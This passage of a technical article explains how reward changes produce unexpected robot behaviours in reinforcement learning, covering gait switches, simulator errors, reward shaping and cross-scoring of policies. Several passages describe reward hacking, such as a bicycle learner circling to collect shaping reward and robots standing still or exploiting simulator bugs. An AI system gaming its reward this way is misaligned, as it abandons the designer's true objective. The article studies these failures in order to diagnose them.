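# Emergent behaviours from reward changes in robot learning, and how to judge whether they are useful

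## Rewards, simulators and what counts as an emergent behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A designer writes a reward, which is a number the machine receives after every action, and a training algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers use it to teach legged robots to walk, robot arms to assemble parts and drones to race. They specify the reward but leave the movements to training, so a modest change to the reward can replace one way of moving with another that nobody asked for, such as a hop in place of a walk. Sometimes the new movement is worth keeping, but sometimes it scores well only because the reward fails to capture what the designer wanted or the simulator gets the physics wrong.

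### States, policies and returns

The state of a two-legged robot in a simulator is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including its joint angles, the speeds of its body parts and the ground. Its action is the set of commands sent to its motors at one instant. The policy is the learned rule, now usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to what it does. A real robot never senses its full state, because sensors are noisy and miss things. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how simulators differ from the real world, therefore defines the policy over a belief, a probability distribution over the states the robot might be in.

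Training tries to raise the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards over an episode (one attempt, from a starting position to a fall or a time limit):

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Starting positions and noise vary, so the target is the expected return, an average over many episodes. Small differences in $\gamma$ can matter a lot, since a reward 100 steps away counts for about 5% of its original size at 0.97 and about 37% at 0.99. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, found the lower value helpful for simple walking and the higher one for copying human movements such as a dance.

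The reward itself is usually a weighted sum. Gymnasium's *Walker2D*, a standard test environment from an open-source collection, has a flat two-legged robot with six motorised joints and this reward at every step:

$$r = w_{\text{up}}\,u + w_{\text{speed}}\,v - w_{\text{effort}}\,\lVert a\rVert^2$$

The value of $u$ is 1 while the robot stays upright and 0 otherwise, $v$ is its forward speed, and $\lVert a\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared motor commands, a rough stand-in for energy use. Each component is a reward term, and the number in front of it is its weight. The default weights are 1, 1 and 0.001. Each of the six commands lies between −1 and 1, so the effort penalty is at most 0.006 per step, which is very small compared with the bonus of 1 for staying upright.

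The formula has no term for feet, so a walk, a shuffle and a one-legged hop at the same speed and effort all get the same reward. Which one appears depends on which is found first in training and which movements are easy for the simulated body.

A reward configuration is one complete choice of terms and weights. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Walker2D*, a variant of the same environment, supplies speed and effort as two separate numbers for the researcher to combine. This is convenient for a weight sweep, which involves training a separate policy for each set of weights in a planned range.

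Rewards for real machines tend to have more terms. According to Seo and colleagues, designers of humanoid controllers often use more than 20, some of which dictate posture and foot placement in detail. Their own reward has fewer than ten, including a guide for foot height and a penalty for jerky commands. A shorter reward leaves more of the movement for training to determine. *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025) aimed for this freedom with a robot inspired by TARS, the machine in the film *Interstellar*. The team had worked out two gaits by hand and suspected that others existed, so they rewarded forward progress and an upright body, penalised energy use, large commands and overextended joints, and used training to search for other gaits.

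The search usually uses a policy-gradient method. The policy assigns probabilities to actions, and the robot acts for a while by sampling from them. A separate estimate predicts the return from each state. If an action led to a higher return than predicted, its "advantage" is positive and the algorithm makes that action more likely in that situation; if the return was lower, the algorithm makes it less likely. The robot then acts again with the updated policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which limits how much the policy gains from each update. It compares each action's new probability with its old one and removes any gain from pushing the ratio beyond a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, to keep one batch of experience from ruining the policy. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that random behaviour gets 0 and the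 best result gets 1, the method averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it. PPO became the standard for training robots in simulation, although Seo and colleagues now get faster results from methods that reuse old experience. All these algorithms only compare returns and don't check whether an action is sensible.

### Why robots train in simulation, and what goes wrong

Robots still usually learn in simulation, partly because they fall so often while learning. In simulated training runs for *STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026), a method for teaching humanoids to walk from little experience, the robot fell about 440 times per run with the best version of the method and more than 2,000 times with a version that lacked its two main ingredients. On hardware, each fall means a reset and more wear. Four-legged robots are steadier, and some already learn to walk on the physical machine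 within minutes. Simulation is also fast. The TARS-inspired robot trained in 2,048 parallel simulations and needed under 15 minutes on a laptop's graphics card.

A simulated robot only approximates the real one, and Aljalbout and colleagues list dozens of ways the two can differ. Simulators usually treat bodies as perfectly rigid and simplify the contact between foot and floor. Simulated motors often deliver their full force at once, while real ones lag. Few simulators model the battery, whose voltage drops under load just when a fast movement needs the most torque. The survey distinguishes the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference between the returns the same policy earns in each. The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, provided the policy does not depend on anything the simulator gets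 wrong.

If a policy can earn more reward by exploiting a modelling error in the simulator, the training algorithm will favour that exploit. The usual defence is domain randomisation, which means varying friction, mass, delay and similar settings during training so that the policy cannot depend on one simulated world. Engineers then attempt sim-to-real transfer by running the policy on a physical robot. The transfer is zero-shot if the policy gets no further training on the robot.

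Even widely used simulators contain plain mistakes. According to the version notes for Gymnasium's walker, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9 in three successive versions. A limp learned in those versions could have come from the unequal friction, so it would not be good evidence of a discovery about walking. The notes also list a reward error that gave the robot the bonus for staying upright even when it was not upright.

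### Three meanings of "emergent"

Researchers call a behaviour emergent for at least three reasons: because the designer did not write it into the reward, because the designer did not expect it, or because it appears abruptly as some setting changes. A behaviour can easily meet one of these criteria without meeting another. For example, when a humanoid learns to walk from a reward for speed and balance, the reward does not specify the gait, but the gait does not surprise the researchers.

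A household robot from a 2026 competition shows another combination. Its policy learned from demonstrations instead of rewards, and the demonstrations contained no examples of recovering from a mistake. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that it recovered anyway, often well enough to carry on with the task. This ability did not arrive suddenly. The team's earlier single-task policies made no attempt to recover, a policy for 50 tasks made tentative attempts, and the policy for 100 tasks tried more often and with less hesitation. (The two multi-task policies came from different years' entries, so the number of tasks may not be the only cause.)

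The abrupt meaning of "emergent" comes mostly from research on language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. Sceptics replied that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found a different cause by training small models from hundreds of seeds (numbers that fix the randomness of a training run). On an addition task, the models split into those that could handle longer sums than they had trained on and those that could not. As the models grew, the share of successes rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. The models still split into two groups under a smoother score.

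That result applies to robots too. A researcher who trains only one policy at each reward weight may see what looks like a sudden switch from walking to hopping, when only the probability of each gait has changed.

### The design, observation and surprise test

In 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, tried to impose some discipline on the word. They worked in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems in software and hardware, and they thought colleagues were using "emergent" as permission to stop explaining. Their test has three conditions:

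- Design: someone built the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language they call L1.
- Observation: an observer who fully knows the design describes what the running system does overall, in a different language, L2.
- Surprise: the causal link between the two descriptions is not obvious to that observer.

Langton's ant passes Ronald and colleagues' test for emergence. It is a simulated insect that moves across a grid, repaints each cell it lands on, and turns left or right according to the cell's colour. After thousands of moves it starts building a repeating "highway" that goes on for ever, and knowing the rules does little to explain why. The roboticist Luc Steels had also described wall-following as emergent in a robot programmed with one behaviour for seeking walls and another for avoiding obstacles, because the robot never senses that it is keeping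 a steady distance from the wall. Ronald and colleagues concluded that this robot fails their test, because anyone who knows about the two behaviours can work out what they will do together.

Their example of simulated birds is more awkward for the test. Three steering rules produce a convincing flock, which in 1987 looked like a clear case of emergence. By 1999 the technique was so common in computer graphics that, as they admitted, one could say the flock no longer passed the test, even though the birds' behaviour had not changed.

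Stepney, Polack and Turner, in *Engineering Emergence*, considered this a fatal defect. Their example is the glider, a pattern that travels across the grid in Conway's Game of Life, a simple computer model in which cells switch on and off. Under the surprise condition, a glider would be emergent only the first time someone saw it, and not even then if they had already heard of it. They kept the two languages and replaced surprise with novelty, meaning that the high-level description needs concepts that the low-level one lacks.

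For robots the objection seems right, because a hopping gait is the same gait whether or not the engineer expected it. The test also fits learning awkwardly because the designer usually writes the goal in the observer's language already. "Move forward" and "hop" are both L2 phrases. Ronald and Sipper (2001) noticed this problem in *Surprise versus unsurprise* when they applied the test to robots whose controllers came from simulated evolution. The workable definition is therefore one that anyone can check by reading the code. An emergent behaviour is a recognisable pattern of action that the reward does not name and the designers did not program.

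Surprise can still measure how well the designer understands the system. Ronald and colleagues suggest that a researcher who treats emergence as a departure from expectations should write those expectations down first. In a weight sweep this takes almost no effort, and it guards against hindsight bias, the tendency to find a result obvious after seeing it.

### Four explanations for a new behaviour

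Suppose a sweep produces a gait that nobody predicted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses much larger risks, points out that a high score does not prove that a system did the intended task, and that an odd action does not prove that it acquired a different goal. This applies equally to a walking robot. The gait has at least four possible explanations.

- The behaviour is a usable skill, which does something a person wants and goes on doing it outside the conditions of training.
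- It is reward hacking: the robot scores well on the written reward (the proxy reward) while failing the outcome the designer wants (the true objective). Imagine a reward that pays the bonus for staying upright at every step, whatever the robot's posture, in episodes that do not end after a fall: a robot lying on its back would go on earning points for standing.
- It is a simulator artefact, which works only because the simulator gets the physics wrong or leaves out a limit.
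- It is the luck of one training run, and another seed under the same reward would have produced something else.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures by artificial selection, and sorts them in much the same way. Some systems satisfied a badly chosen goal, some exploited bugs, and others found solutions that were better than the researchers expected or close to ones found in nature. The editors picked the anecdotes from 90 submissions, so the collection is good evidence that all these things happen, but it doesn't show how often.

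Repeated training runs are needed to show how much a result depends on luck. Bohlinger and Peters report such runs for the harder settings of their humanoid experiments, which used softer joint control and no mirrored training data. One robot learned to walk within the allotted 83 minutes of experience in four of seven runs, and another did so in one of three. Each robot's runs used the same reward and differed only in the seed. Luck can also determine which strategy appears. For simulated microrobots swimming through blood capillaries, *Reinforcement Learning Enables Autonomous Microrobot Navigation and Intervention in Simulated Blood Capillaries* (2026) reports 30 training runs for each combination of robot parameters. The policies fell into distinct groups. In one, the robot sat idle much of the time and let random jostling turn it around, while in another it swam almost continuously.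 The groups did not correspond to the robots' size or speed, so chance during training is a likely source of the difference.

The explanations can overlap. If the designer wanted a robot that could carry a tray, a hop might defeat the purpose of the reward and also depend on floor friction that no real floor has. A lucky training run can find a good skill, because luck explains why the behaviour appeared, not whether it works. The same behaviour may also be reward hacking for one purpose and a skill for another. Crawling is a failure if the robot was meant to walk, but someone inspecting the space under a building might want a robot that crawls.

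For this reason, a claim that a behaviour is useful needs to name the task. Ronald and Sipper imagine an engineer who evolves a robot to clear litter from offices at night. It picks up 72% of the items by strange routes that the engineer cannot explain, and the client is delighted. The 72% describes the robot's performance in those offices, and the engineer would have to evolve it again for a new building or a different disposal policy. For an emergent behaviour, the corresponding measurement is a reuse test, which measures how well the behaviour performs, or how much training it saves, on a named task it was not trained for.

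## Why a small change in the reward can change the whole behaviour

Suppose an engineer raises the weight on a robot's energy penalty by a few per cent and retrains the robot, which now hops instead of walking. Hopping may be the best policy under the new reward, or walking may still be best and the training run failed to find it. The hop looks the same on video in both cases. If hopping is best, the engineer has to change the reward to get the walk back. If walking is still best, better training under the same reward may be enough.

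### How the best gait switches

Weights affect the return of a fixed policy in a simple way. An engineer can run a trained policy and record the discounted total of each reward term. The policy's return under any set of weights is then the sum of those totals, each multiplied by its weight. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), a review of decision problems with several goals, gives the general statement: the return is linear in the weights. With one task term and one energy term,

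$$J = T - \lambda E$$

where $T$ is the policy's task score, $E$ is the energy it uses and $\lambda$ is the energy weight.

A hypothetical four-legged robot can bound, trot or canter. Bounding gets the most done and uses the most energy, trotting gets the least done and uses the least, and cantering is in between on both counts.

| Gait | Task score | Energy | $J$ at λ = 0.1 | $J$ at λ = 0.25 | $J$ at λ = 0.4 |
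|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | 10 | 8 | 9.20 | 8.00 | 6.80 |
| Canter | 9.4 | 6.2 | 8.78 | 7.85 | 6.92 |
| Trot | 9 | 4 | 8.60 | 8.00 | 7.40 |

Each gait's reward is a straight line when plotted against λ. The line for bounding starts highest and falls fastest, and it meets the line for trotting where 10 − 8λ = 9 − 4λ, at λ = 0.25. The best gait changes from bounding to trotting as λ rises past that value.

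The best achievable return follows whichever line is highest, so its slope changes at λ = 0.25, but its value doesn't jump. It falls from 8.08 at λ = 0.24 to 7.96 at λ = 0.26, a drop of about 1.5%. Over the same range, the robot's energy use halves, its task score falls by a tenth and its legs move in a different pattern. Someone watching only the return would probably miss the switch, even if the outcome the designer cares about had dropped suddenly. This is a good reason to track individual reward components as well as the total, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises.

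The shape of that upper line also gives a way to check a weight sweep. Its slope at any λ is minus the energy use of the best gait, and the slope never gets steeper as λ rises. So under perfect training, a higher energy weight never produces a policy that uses more energy. If energy use in a sweep rises with the penalty by more than measurement noise, training failed to find the best policy for at least one of the weights.

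Most small changes to a weight don't cause a switch in behaviour. Suppose a trotting robot earns $v$ for moving at speed $v$ and loses $\lambda v^2$ for the energy it uses, where $\lambda$ is the weight on energy. The best speed is then $1/(2\lambda)$, so raising $\lambda$ from 0.24 to 0.26 slows the robot from about 2.08 to 1.92 without changing its gait. Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) observe in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* that the best policy tends to vary smoothly with the reward, with a few abrupt jumps. Exceptions can be constructed, but they report seeing none in practice.

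### A good gait that no weight selects

The canter does not score highest at any λ, because bounding beats it at every λ below about 0.33 and trotting beats it at every λ above about 0.18. A sweep over the weight λ would therefore not find the canter, however small the steps. The canter comes closest at λ = 0.25, where it scores 0.15 below the best gait.

But neither rival beats the canter on both counts, since the canter uses less energy than the bound and gets more done than the trot. This makes the canter Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy is at least as good on every count and better on one. In a similar example from the 2014 survey, one policy mines only the first mineral, another mines only the second, and a third goes to a site with some of each. If the mixed site is poorer overall, no set of prices makes it the most profitable, even though an owner with two kinds of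 customer might want it.

Theorists seem to disagree about how serious this problem is. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) still trains robots with weighted sums, on the grounds that they can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if random policies are allowed. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that each Pareto-optimal policy has a set of weights that selects it when policies may choose actions at random, but that a sweep over the weights can miss some of these policies when every action must be fixed.

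In the gait example, a robot that tosses a coin at the start of each trip to choose between bounding and trotting averages a task score of 9.5 and an energy use of 6. Both averages are better than the canter's, so once coin-tossing is allowed, the canter is no longer Pareto optimal and the sweep has missed nothing.

However, the engineer may need every trip to meet the requirements, not just the average. Suppose the battery allows 7 units of energy per trip and the job requires a task score of at least 9.2 every time. Only the canter meets both requirements, because bounding drains the battery, trotting scores too low, and the coin-tossing robot fails in one of these ways on every trip.

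One way to reach the canter is to replace the weighted sum with a rule that picks the gait whose worst shortfall from the best available values is smallest. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* favours a rule of this kind, called Tchebycheff scalarisation. In the example, the best available values are a task score of 10 and an energy use of 4. If each unit of excess energy counts as 0.3 of a unit of task score, the worst shortfall is 1.2 for the bound, 1 for the trot and 0.66 for the canter, so the rule picks the canter. However, this score depends on the totals for the whole episode, so it no longer splits into a separate reward for each step, which standard training algorithms rely on.

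### Ties and jumps in general

A real robot has infinitely many possible policies, and Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, worked out what happens in general. The paper is about language models, but its core results hold for any decision process that meets some mathematical conditions. Roughly, the sets of states and actions must be closed and bounded, and the rewards and the probabilities of what happens next must vary continuously. (Feet hitting the ground stretch the last condition, because contact forces change almost instantly.)

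The best achievable return is stable. Let $Q^*_R(s,a)$ be the best return still available under reward $R$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let the double bars stand for the largest difference over all states and actions. Then

$$\lVert Q^*_{R_1} - Q^*_{R_2} \rVert_\infty \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert R_1 - R_2 \rVert_\infty$$

If the reward changes by at most ε at every step, the return of any policy changes by at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, this bound is 100ε. Doubling the effort weight in Gymnasium's two-legged walker changes the reward by at most 0.006 per step, so it changes the best return by at most 0.6. For comparison, a walker that stays upright indefinitely collects 100 from the upright bonus alone.

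Xu proves that the policy changes continuously with the reward if each state has a single best action, both under the current reward and under all rewards close to it. If two actions tie for best in some state, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can flip the choice. To construct such a change, Xu picks one of the tied actions, raises its value by a small amount ε, and uses the Bellman equation to work backwards to the reward that would produce the altered values. The equation sets an action's value equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The resulting reward differs from the original by less than 2ε and makes the chosen action the only best one.

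Choosing at random among tied actions doesn't prevent the jump. Two tied actions each have a probability of one half, so breaking the tie moves half of the probability at once. With more tied actions, the share that moves is larger.

Xu's proof allows changes anywhere in the reward, but an engineer who adjusts a single weight has less freedom. Changing the energy weight λ breaks the tie between bounding and trotting because the two gaits use different amounts of energy. But a symmetrical robot may be able to gallop with either its left or its right leg leading, with exactly the same score and energy use. No value of λ separates these two gallops, so which one appears depends on the seed.

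Near-ties between behaviours probably occur on real robots too. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) trained ANYmal, a dog-sized four-legged robot, to run as fast as it could. The physical robot reached 1.5 metres per second with an odd gait, similar to a trot with long, uneven periods in the air. The team suspected that this was one of several near-optimal ways to run, but didn't look for the others. If they were right, a slightly different reward could have produced another gait.

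### Softening the switch with randomness

Engineers can use entropy regularisation to make the best policy change gradually as the reward changes. This method adds a bonus for unpredictability to the reward at every step. The best policy then spreads its probability over all the actions, favouring those with higher values. A number called the temperature, α, controls how evenly the probability is spread.

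Applied to a choice between the bound and the trot, the rule is

$$p(\text{trot}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(J_{\text{bound}} - J_{\text{trot}})/\alpha}}$$

At a temperature of 0.1, the share of trotting rises from about 40% at λ = 0.24 to 60% at λ = 0.26. Without the bonus, it would rise from 0% to 100%.

Xu proves that this works in general, at least when the set of possible actions is finite. In any state, the share of probability that moves between actions is at most 1/(2α(1 − γ)) times the largest change in the reward. This guarantee can be weak. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 500, so a reward change of 0.002 per step raises the bound to 1, which allows a complete change of behaviour. The policy still changes continuously, but the change may be steep enough to look like a jump in any practical sweep.

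A softened policy sometimes makes the robot take the worse option. In the two-gait example, the robot rarely chooses the inferior gait unless the two are nearly equal, so the average loss never exceeds about 0.03. But a real policy randomises its motor commands at every step, and the losses can accumulate. Xu also points out that a softened policy may be less decisive, which matters in tasks that need precision.

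These results all describe the best policy for a given reward. They don't guarantee that training will find it.

### When training settles on something else

Training improves a policy in small steps, using only what the robot has tried so far. It can therefore stop at a local optimum, a policy that earns more reward than any similar policy but less than some quite different one. Standing still is a common example.

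Another invented robot earns a reward equal to its speed minus a weight times its effort. Standing still earns 0. A proper walk has a speed of 1 and an effort of 1. At the start of training the robot only flails, with a speed of 0.1 and an effort of 1. If the effort weight is 0.09, flailing earns 0.01 per step, slightly more than standing, so training encourages movement and the robot has a chance to discover how to walk. If the weight is 0.11, flailing earns −0.01, so training makes the movements smaller. The robot then becomes less likely to try anything resembling a step, and it ends up standing still.

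The best policy hardly changed. Walking earns 0.91 per step at the lower weight and 0.89 at the higher one, and standing doesn't become the best policy until the weight reaches 1. For every weight between 0.1 and 1, standing is a trap. (Real training is less crude, since it can pick out the more useful movements from the flailing, but the pressure works in the same direction.)

The ANYmal team found that low penalties on joint torque and speed produced unnatural movements, while high penalties made the robot stand still. They therefore phased in the penalties. They kept the reward terms for the task itself at full strength and multiplied all the others by a factor that rose from 0.3 towards 1 during training. The robot learned to move while the penalties were small and refined its gait as they grew. The team report that the starting value was easy to set because they could see within the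 first hundred rounds of training whether the robot tended to freeze.

*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a robot that ignored the reward for following speed commands and stood still, which avoided several penalties at once. The team started its penalties at zero and increased them gradually. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) did the same when training a large collection of computer-generated robots with different numbers of joints and feet. The gradual increase made training less sensitive to the exact weights, and one set of weights worked for every body, although the team adjusted four of them to improve the humanoids' gait style.

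Phasing in penalties also carries a risk. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that poorly monitored changes to the reward can leave a policy suited to an intermediate objective instead of the final one. The invented four-legged robot might learn to bound while the energy penalty is small and keep bounding after λ passes 0.25, because every gait between a bound and a trot is clumsy. The same could happen in a sweep that saves time by starting each training run from the previous policy. The robot would then switch gaits above 0.25 when the weight is increasing and below 0.25 when it is decreasing. Training from scratch at each weight, or running the sweep in both directions, would reveal this lag.

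### Scoring both policies under both rewards

To tell a changed optimum from a failed search, researchers can take the policies trained under the old and new rewards and score each under both. If the old policy scores higher than the new one under the new reward, the new policy is not the best available, and the change in behaviour comes from the failed search.

| Policy | Score at the lower weight | Score at the higher weight |
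|---|---|---|
| Bound, trained at λ = 0.24 | 8.08 | 7.92 |
| Trot, trained at λ = 0.26 | 8.04 | 7.96 |
| Walk, trained at effort weight 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Stand, trained at effort weight 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

The bound and the trot each score higher than the other under the reward that produced them, as they should if the best gait has switched. The walk scores higher than standing under both rewards, so the robot stands still because training failed. If the new policy scores higher than the old one even under the old reward, the original training run fell short, and the change in the reward may simply have helped the robot get out of a local optimum.

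If each policy scores higher than the other under the reward it was trained on, the change in reward may have changed which behaviour is optimal. The result doesn't prove this, because an undiscovered policy could score higher than both. It is easier to show that training failed to find the best policy, since one policy that scores higher under the same reward is enough.

Cross-scoring takes little work because the return is linear in the weights. One set of test episodes gives the total for each of a policy's reward terms, and the policy's score at every weight in the sweep is a weighted sum of those totals. Plotting each policy's scores as a line shows which training runs ended below a policy that was already available. The comparison requires the same discount factor, rules for ending episodes and starting positions for every policy. According to the 2014 survey, the starting positions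 can affect which policies are best. If the designer phased in the penalties, the scores should use their final values.

Close to a switching point, the differences are small and noise can hide them. The bound and the trot differ by 0.04 at both λ = 0.24 and λ = 0.26. If the standard deviation between episodes is 0.5, each gait needs about 1,250 test episodes before that difference is twice its standard error. At λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, the difference is 0.2, and about 50 episodes per gait are enough. It therefore makes sense to compare policies from weights a little further apart and to test several seeds at each weight.

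Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, ran what amounts to this test on a large scale. They divided each reward into a task part and a behaviour part, with the latter covering things like jerky movement and effort:

$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{task}} + w\,r_{\text{behaviour}}$$

Some policies trained on the full reward from the start. Others trained on the task part alone until their progress levelled off, and then $w$ rose gradually to its final value. The method stores the two parts of the reward separately, so it can rescore old experience as $w$ changes.

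On four simulated robot-arm tasks with $w$ = 0.25, learning the task first raised the success rate from 62.1% to 97.6% and the average full reward from 0.282 to 0.349. On 12 other simulated control tasks, the full reward rose from 0.637 to 0.690 and the task part from 0.419 to 0.594. Policies trained on the full reward from the start therefore scored lower on it than policies that spent much of their training on the task part alone. So the behaviour terms had kept training from finding better policies, rather than making failure the best option. Soft Actor-Critic, one of the two algorithms in the study, includes an entropy bonus that makes the optimum smoother, but its success rate on the arm tasks still dropped sharply when $w$ rose from 0 to 0.25.

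In some environments, however, the task-first policies earned less of the full reward. Freitag and colleagues say this happened mostly where policies could exploit the behaviour terms without learning the task. With a mobile robot and the other algorithm, TD3, learning the task first gave equal or better success rates but a slightly lower reward. In cases like these, a less useful policy scores higher, so better training would not help and the designer needs to change the reward.

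At $w$ = 0.75, both methods had success rates near zero on the arm tasks. We can't tell from the success rates alone whether the policy that earns the most reward no longer does the task, or whether both methods failed to find a good policy. Scoring the successful policies from $w$ = 0.25 under the 0.75 reward would help to distinguish the two. If they score higher than the policies that failed, doing the task still earned more reward than failing at it, and both methods had missed a better policy.

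### Reward changes that leave the best policy alone

Some reward changes cannot change which policy is best, however large they are. The simplest is multiplying the entire reward by a positive number, which multiplies every policy's return by the same amount and so keeps their ranking the same. This means only the ratios between the weights matter. The ANYmal team relied on this when they fixed the penalty for a fall at 1 and tuned everything else around it.

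Scaling the reward can still affect training. With an entropy bonus, multiplying the reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 10. In the earlier example, the share of trotting would then rise from about 2% at λ = 0.24 to 98% at λ = 0.26, instead of from 40% to 60%. Adding a constant to the reward at every step makes no difference if all episodes have the same length. But if a fall ends the episode, a positive constant rewards survival, and a negative one can make falling early the best way to limit the total penalty.

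Designers often want to speed up learning by adding extra rewards, a practice called reward shaping, but a careless addition can change which behaviour earns the most reward. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described training a learning system to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. It rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward whenever it headed towards the goal.

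Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state, with higher numbers for more promising states. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is called potential-based shaping. Over an episode of $T$ steps, almost everything cancels:

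$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the robot started, so it changes the return of every policy from that start by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides of the same title, works through a small version of the bicycle problem without discounting. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If each step in the right direction also gives a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back together give 2 − 1 = 1, so a bicycle that repeats them for long enough collects more reward than it would by reaching the goal. If the bonus comes instead from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the step back loses the 3 again, and the round trip gives 2 − 4 = −2, the same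 as without the bonus.

A good potential can greatly speed up learning. The ideal potential is the best achievable return from each state, because the robot then only has to look one step ahead. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any added reward not based on a potential can change the best policy in at least one environment, though not necessarily in every one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of changes that leave the best policy the same for a given task. For the invented four-legged robot, bounding stays the best gait as λ rises from 0 to 0.24, but the engineer has to know the gaits' scores to be sure of that.

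Potential-based shaping is therefore also useful for diagnosing why a behaviour changed. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, it has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is. It changes where the search begins but not the goal. If a robot's gait changes after an engineer adds a potential-based term, the cause must be the search or a tie between equally good gaits.

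Most rewards for real robots don't have this protection. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of humanoid running, notes that earlier tests of the method mostly used grid worlds and other simple systems, while most successful robot learning relied on more direct hints. An energy penalty doesn't fit the formula, because a robot that walks across a room and back to its original pose returns to the same potential without recovering the energy it used. Changing the weight on energy can therefore change which gait is best, and checking whether it did requires cross-scoring.

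## Choosing how to vary the reward

An engineer can also change a reward on purpose to find out what else a robot can do. The main options are to change the weights on the reward's terms, reward the robot for behaving differently, keep a collection of good but dissimilar controllers, have a language model write the reward, or reward only success. These methods differ in which behaviours they can find, how much training they need and how easily the engineer can trace a new behaviour to its cause.

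### Changing the weights

The simplest method is to sweep the reward weights. In a grid search, the engineer tries every combination of a few values for each weight. With $k$ weights, $m$ values of each and $s$ seeds per combination, this takes $m^k s$ training runs. Even a sweep of 25 configurations, the size of one published for a pouring robot, takes 125 runs with five seeds per configuration.

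A grid of reward weights quickly becomes too large to search when the reward has many terms. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained a 51-centimetre humanoid to play one-against-one football with a reward of eight terms. Only the ratios between weights matter, so one weight can stay fixed, but trying three values for each of the other seven still gives 2,187 configurations. The last stage of training took 68 hours, so repeating it once for each configuration, one after another, would take about 17 years.

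Adding random noise to the weights covers more ground with fewer runs. The engineer starts from a set of weights $\bar w_k$ that works and draws new ones around it:

$$w_k = \bar w_k\, e^{\sigma \varepsilon_k}$$

Here $\varepsilon_k$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. At $\sigma = 0.7$, about two thirds of the draws lie within a factor of two of the starting value. With 25 configurations and two weights, a square grid covers five values of each weight, while random draws cover 25. This helps when only one of the weights matters and the engineer doesn't know which. But any two runs differ in every weight, so the engineer can't tell which change mattered by comparing them.

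The football project shows how much a small weight can matter. In the first stage of training, the robot learned to score against an opponent that fell over almost immediately. A goal had a weight of 1,000 and forward speed a weight of 0.1, so before discounting, one goal earned as much reward as about seven minutes of walking at the real robot's measured speed of 0.57 metres per second. But when Haarnoja and colleagues removed the speed term, the robot did not learn to score at all. With a smaller weight on speed, it learned later and ended up slightly better. The speed term was too small to have much influence on which policy was best, so its main effect was probably on the search for that policy. Each full training run for this skill took 158 hours, so even a short sweep of weights needs a lot of computing time.

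Multi-objective methods keep the total for each reward term separate and look for a set of policies that covers the possible trade-offs. Some use the results so far to choose the next weight. For the invented robot that can bound, trot or canter, an engineer could start at λ = 0 and λ = 0.5, where the best gaits are the bound and the trot. The next weight to try is λ = 0.25, where both gaits score 8.00. If training finds a policy that scores more than 8.00 there, the engineer repeats the step on either side of that weight. If the best score there is 8.00, no other gait can beat both of them at any weight between the first two, because the curve of best achievable returns never bends downwards. Three configurations can then replace the whole grid, provided that training finds the best policy each time.

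Like any weight sweep, this procedure doesn't find the canter and can't separate the left-leading gallop from the right-leading one. It also can trade off only the quantities the designer thought to measure.

### Rewarding novelty and distinguishable skills

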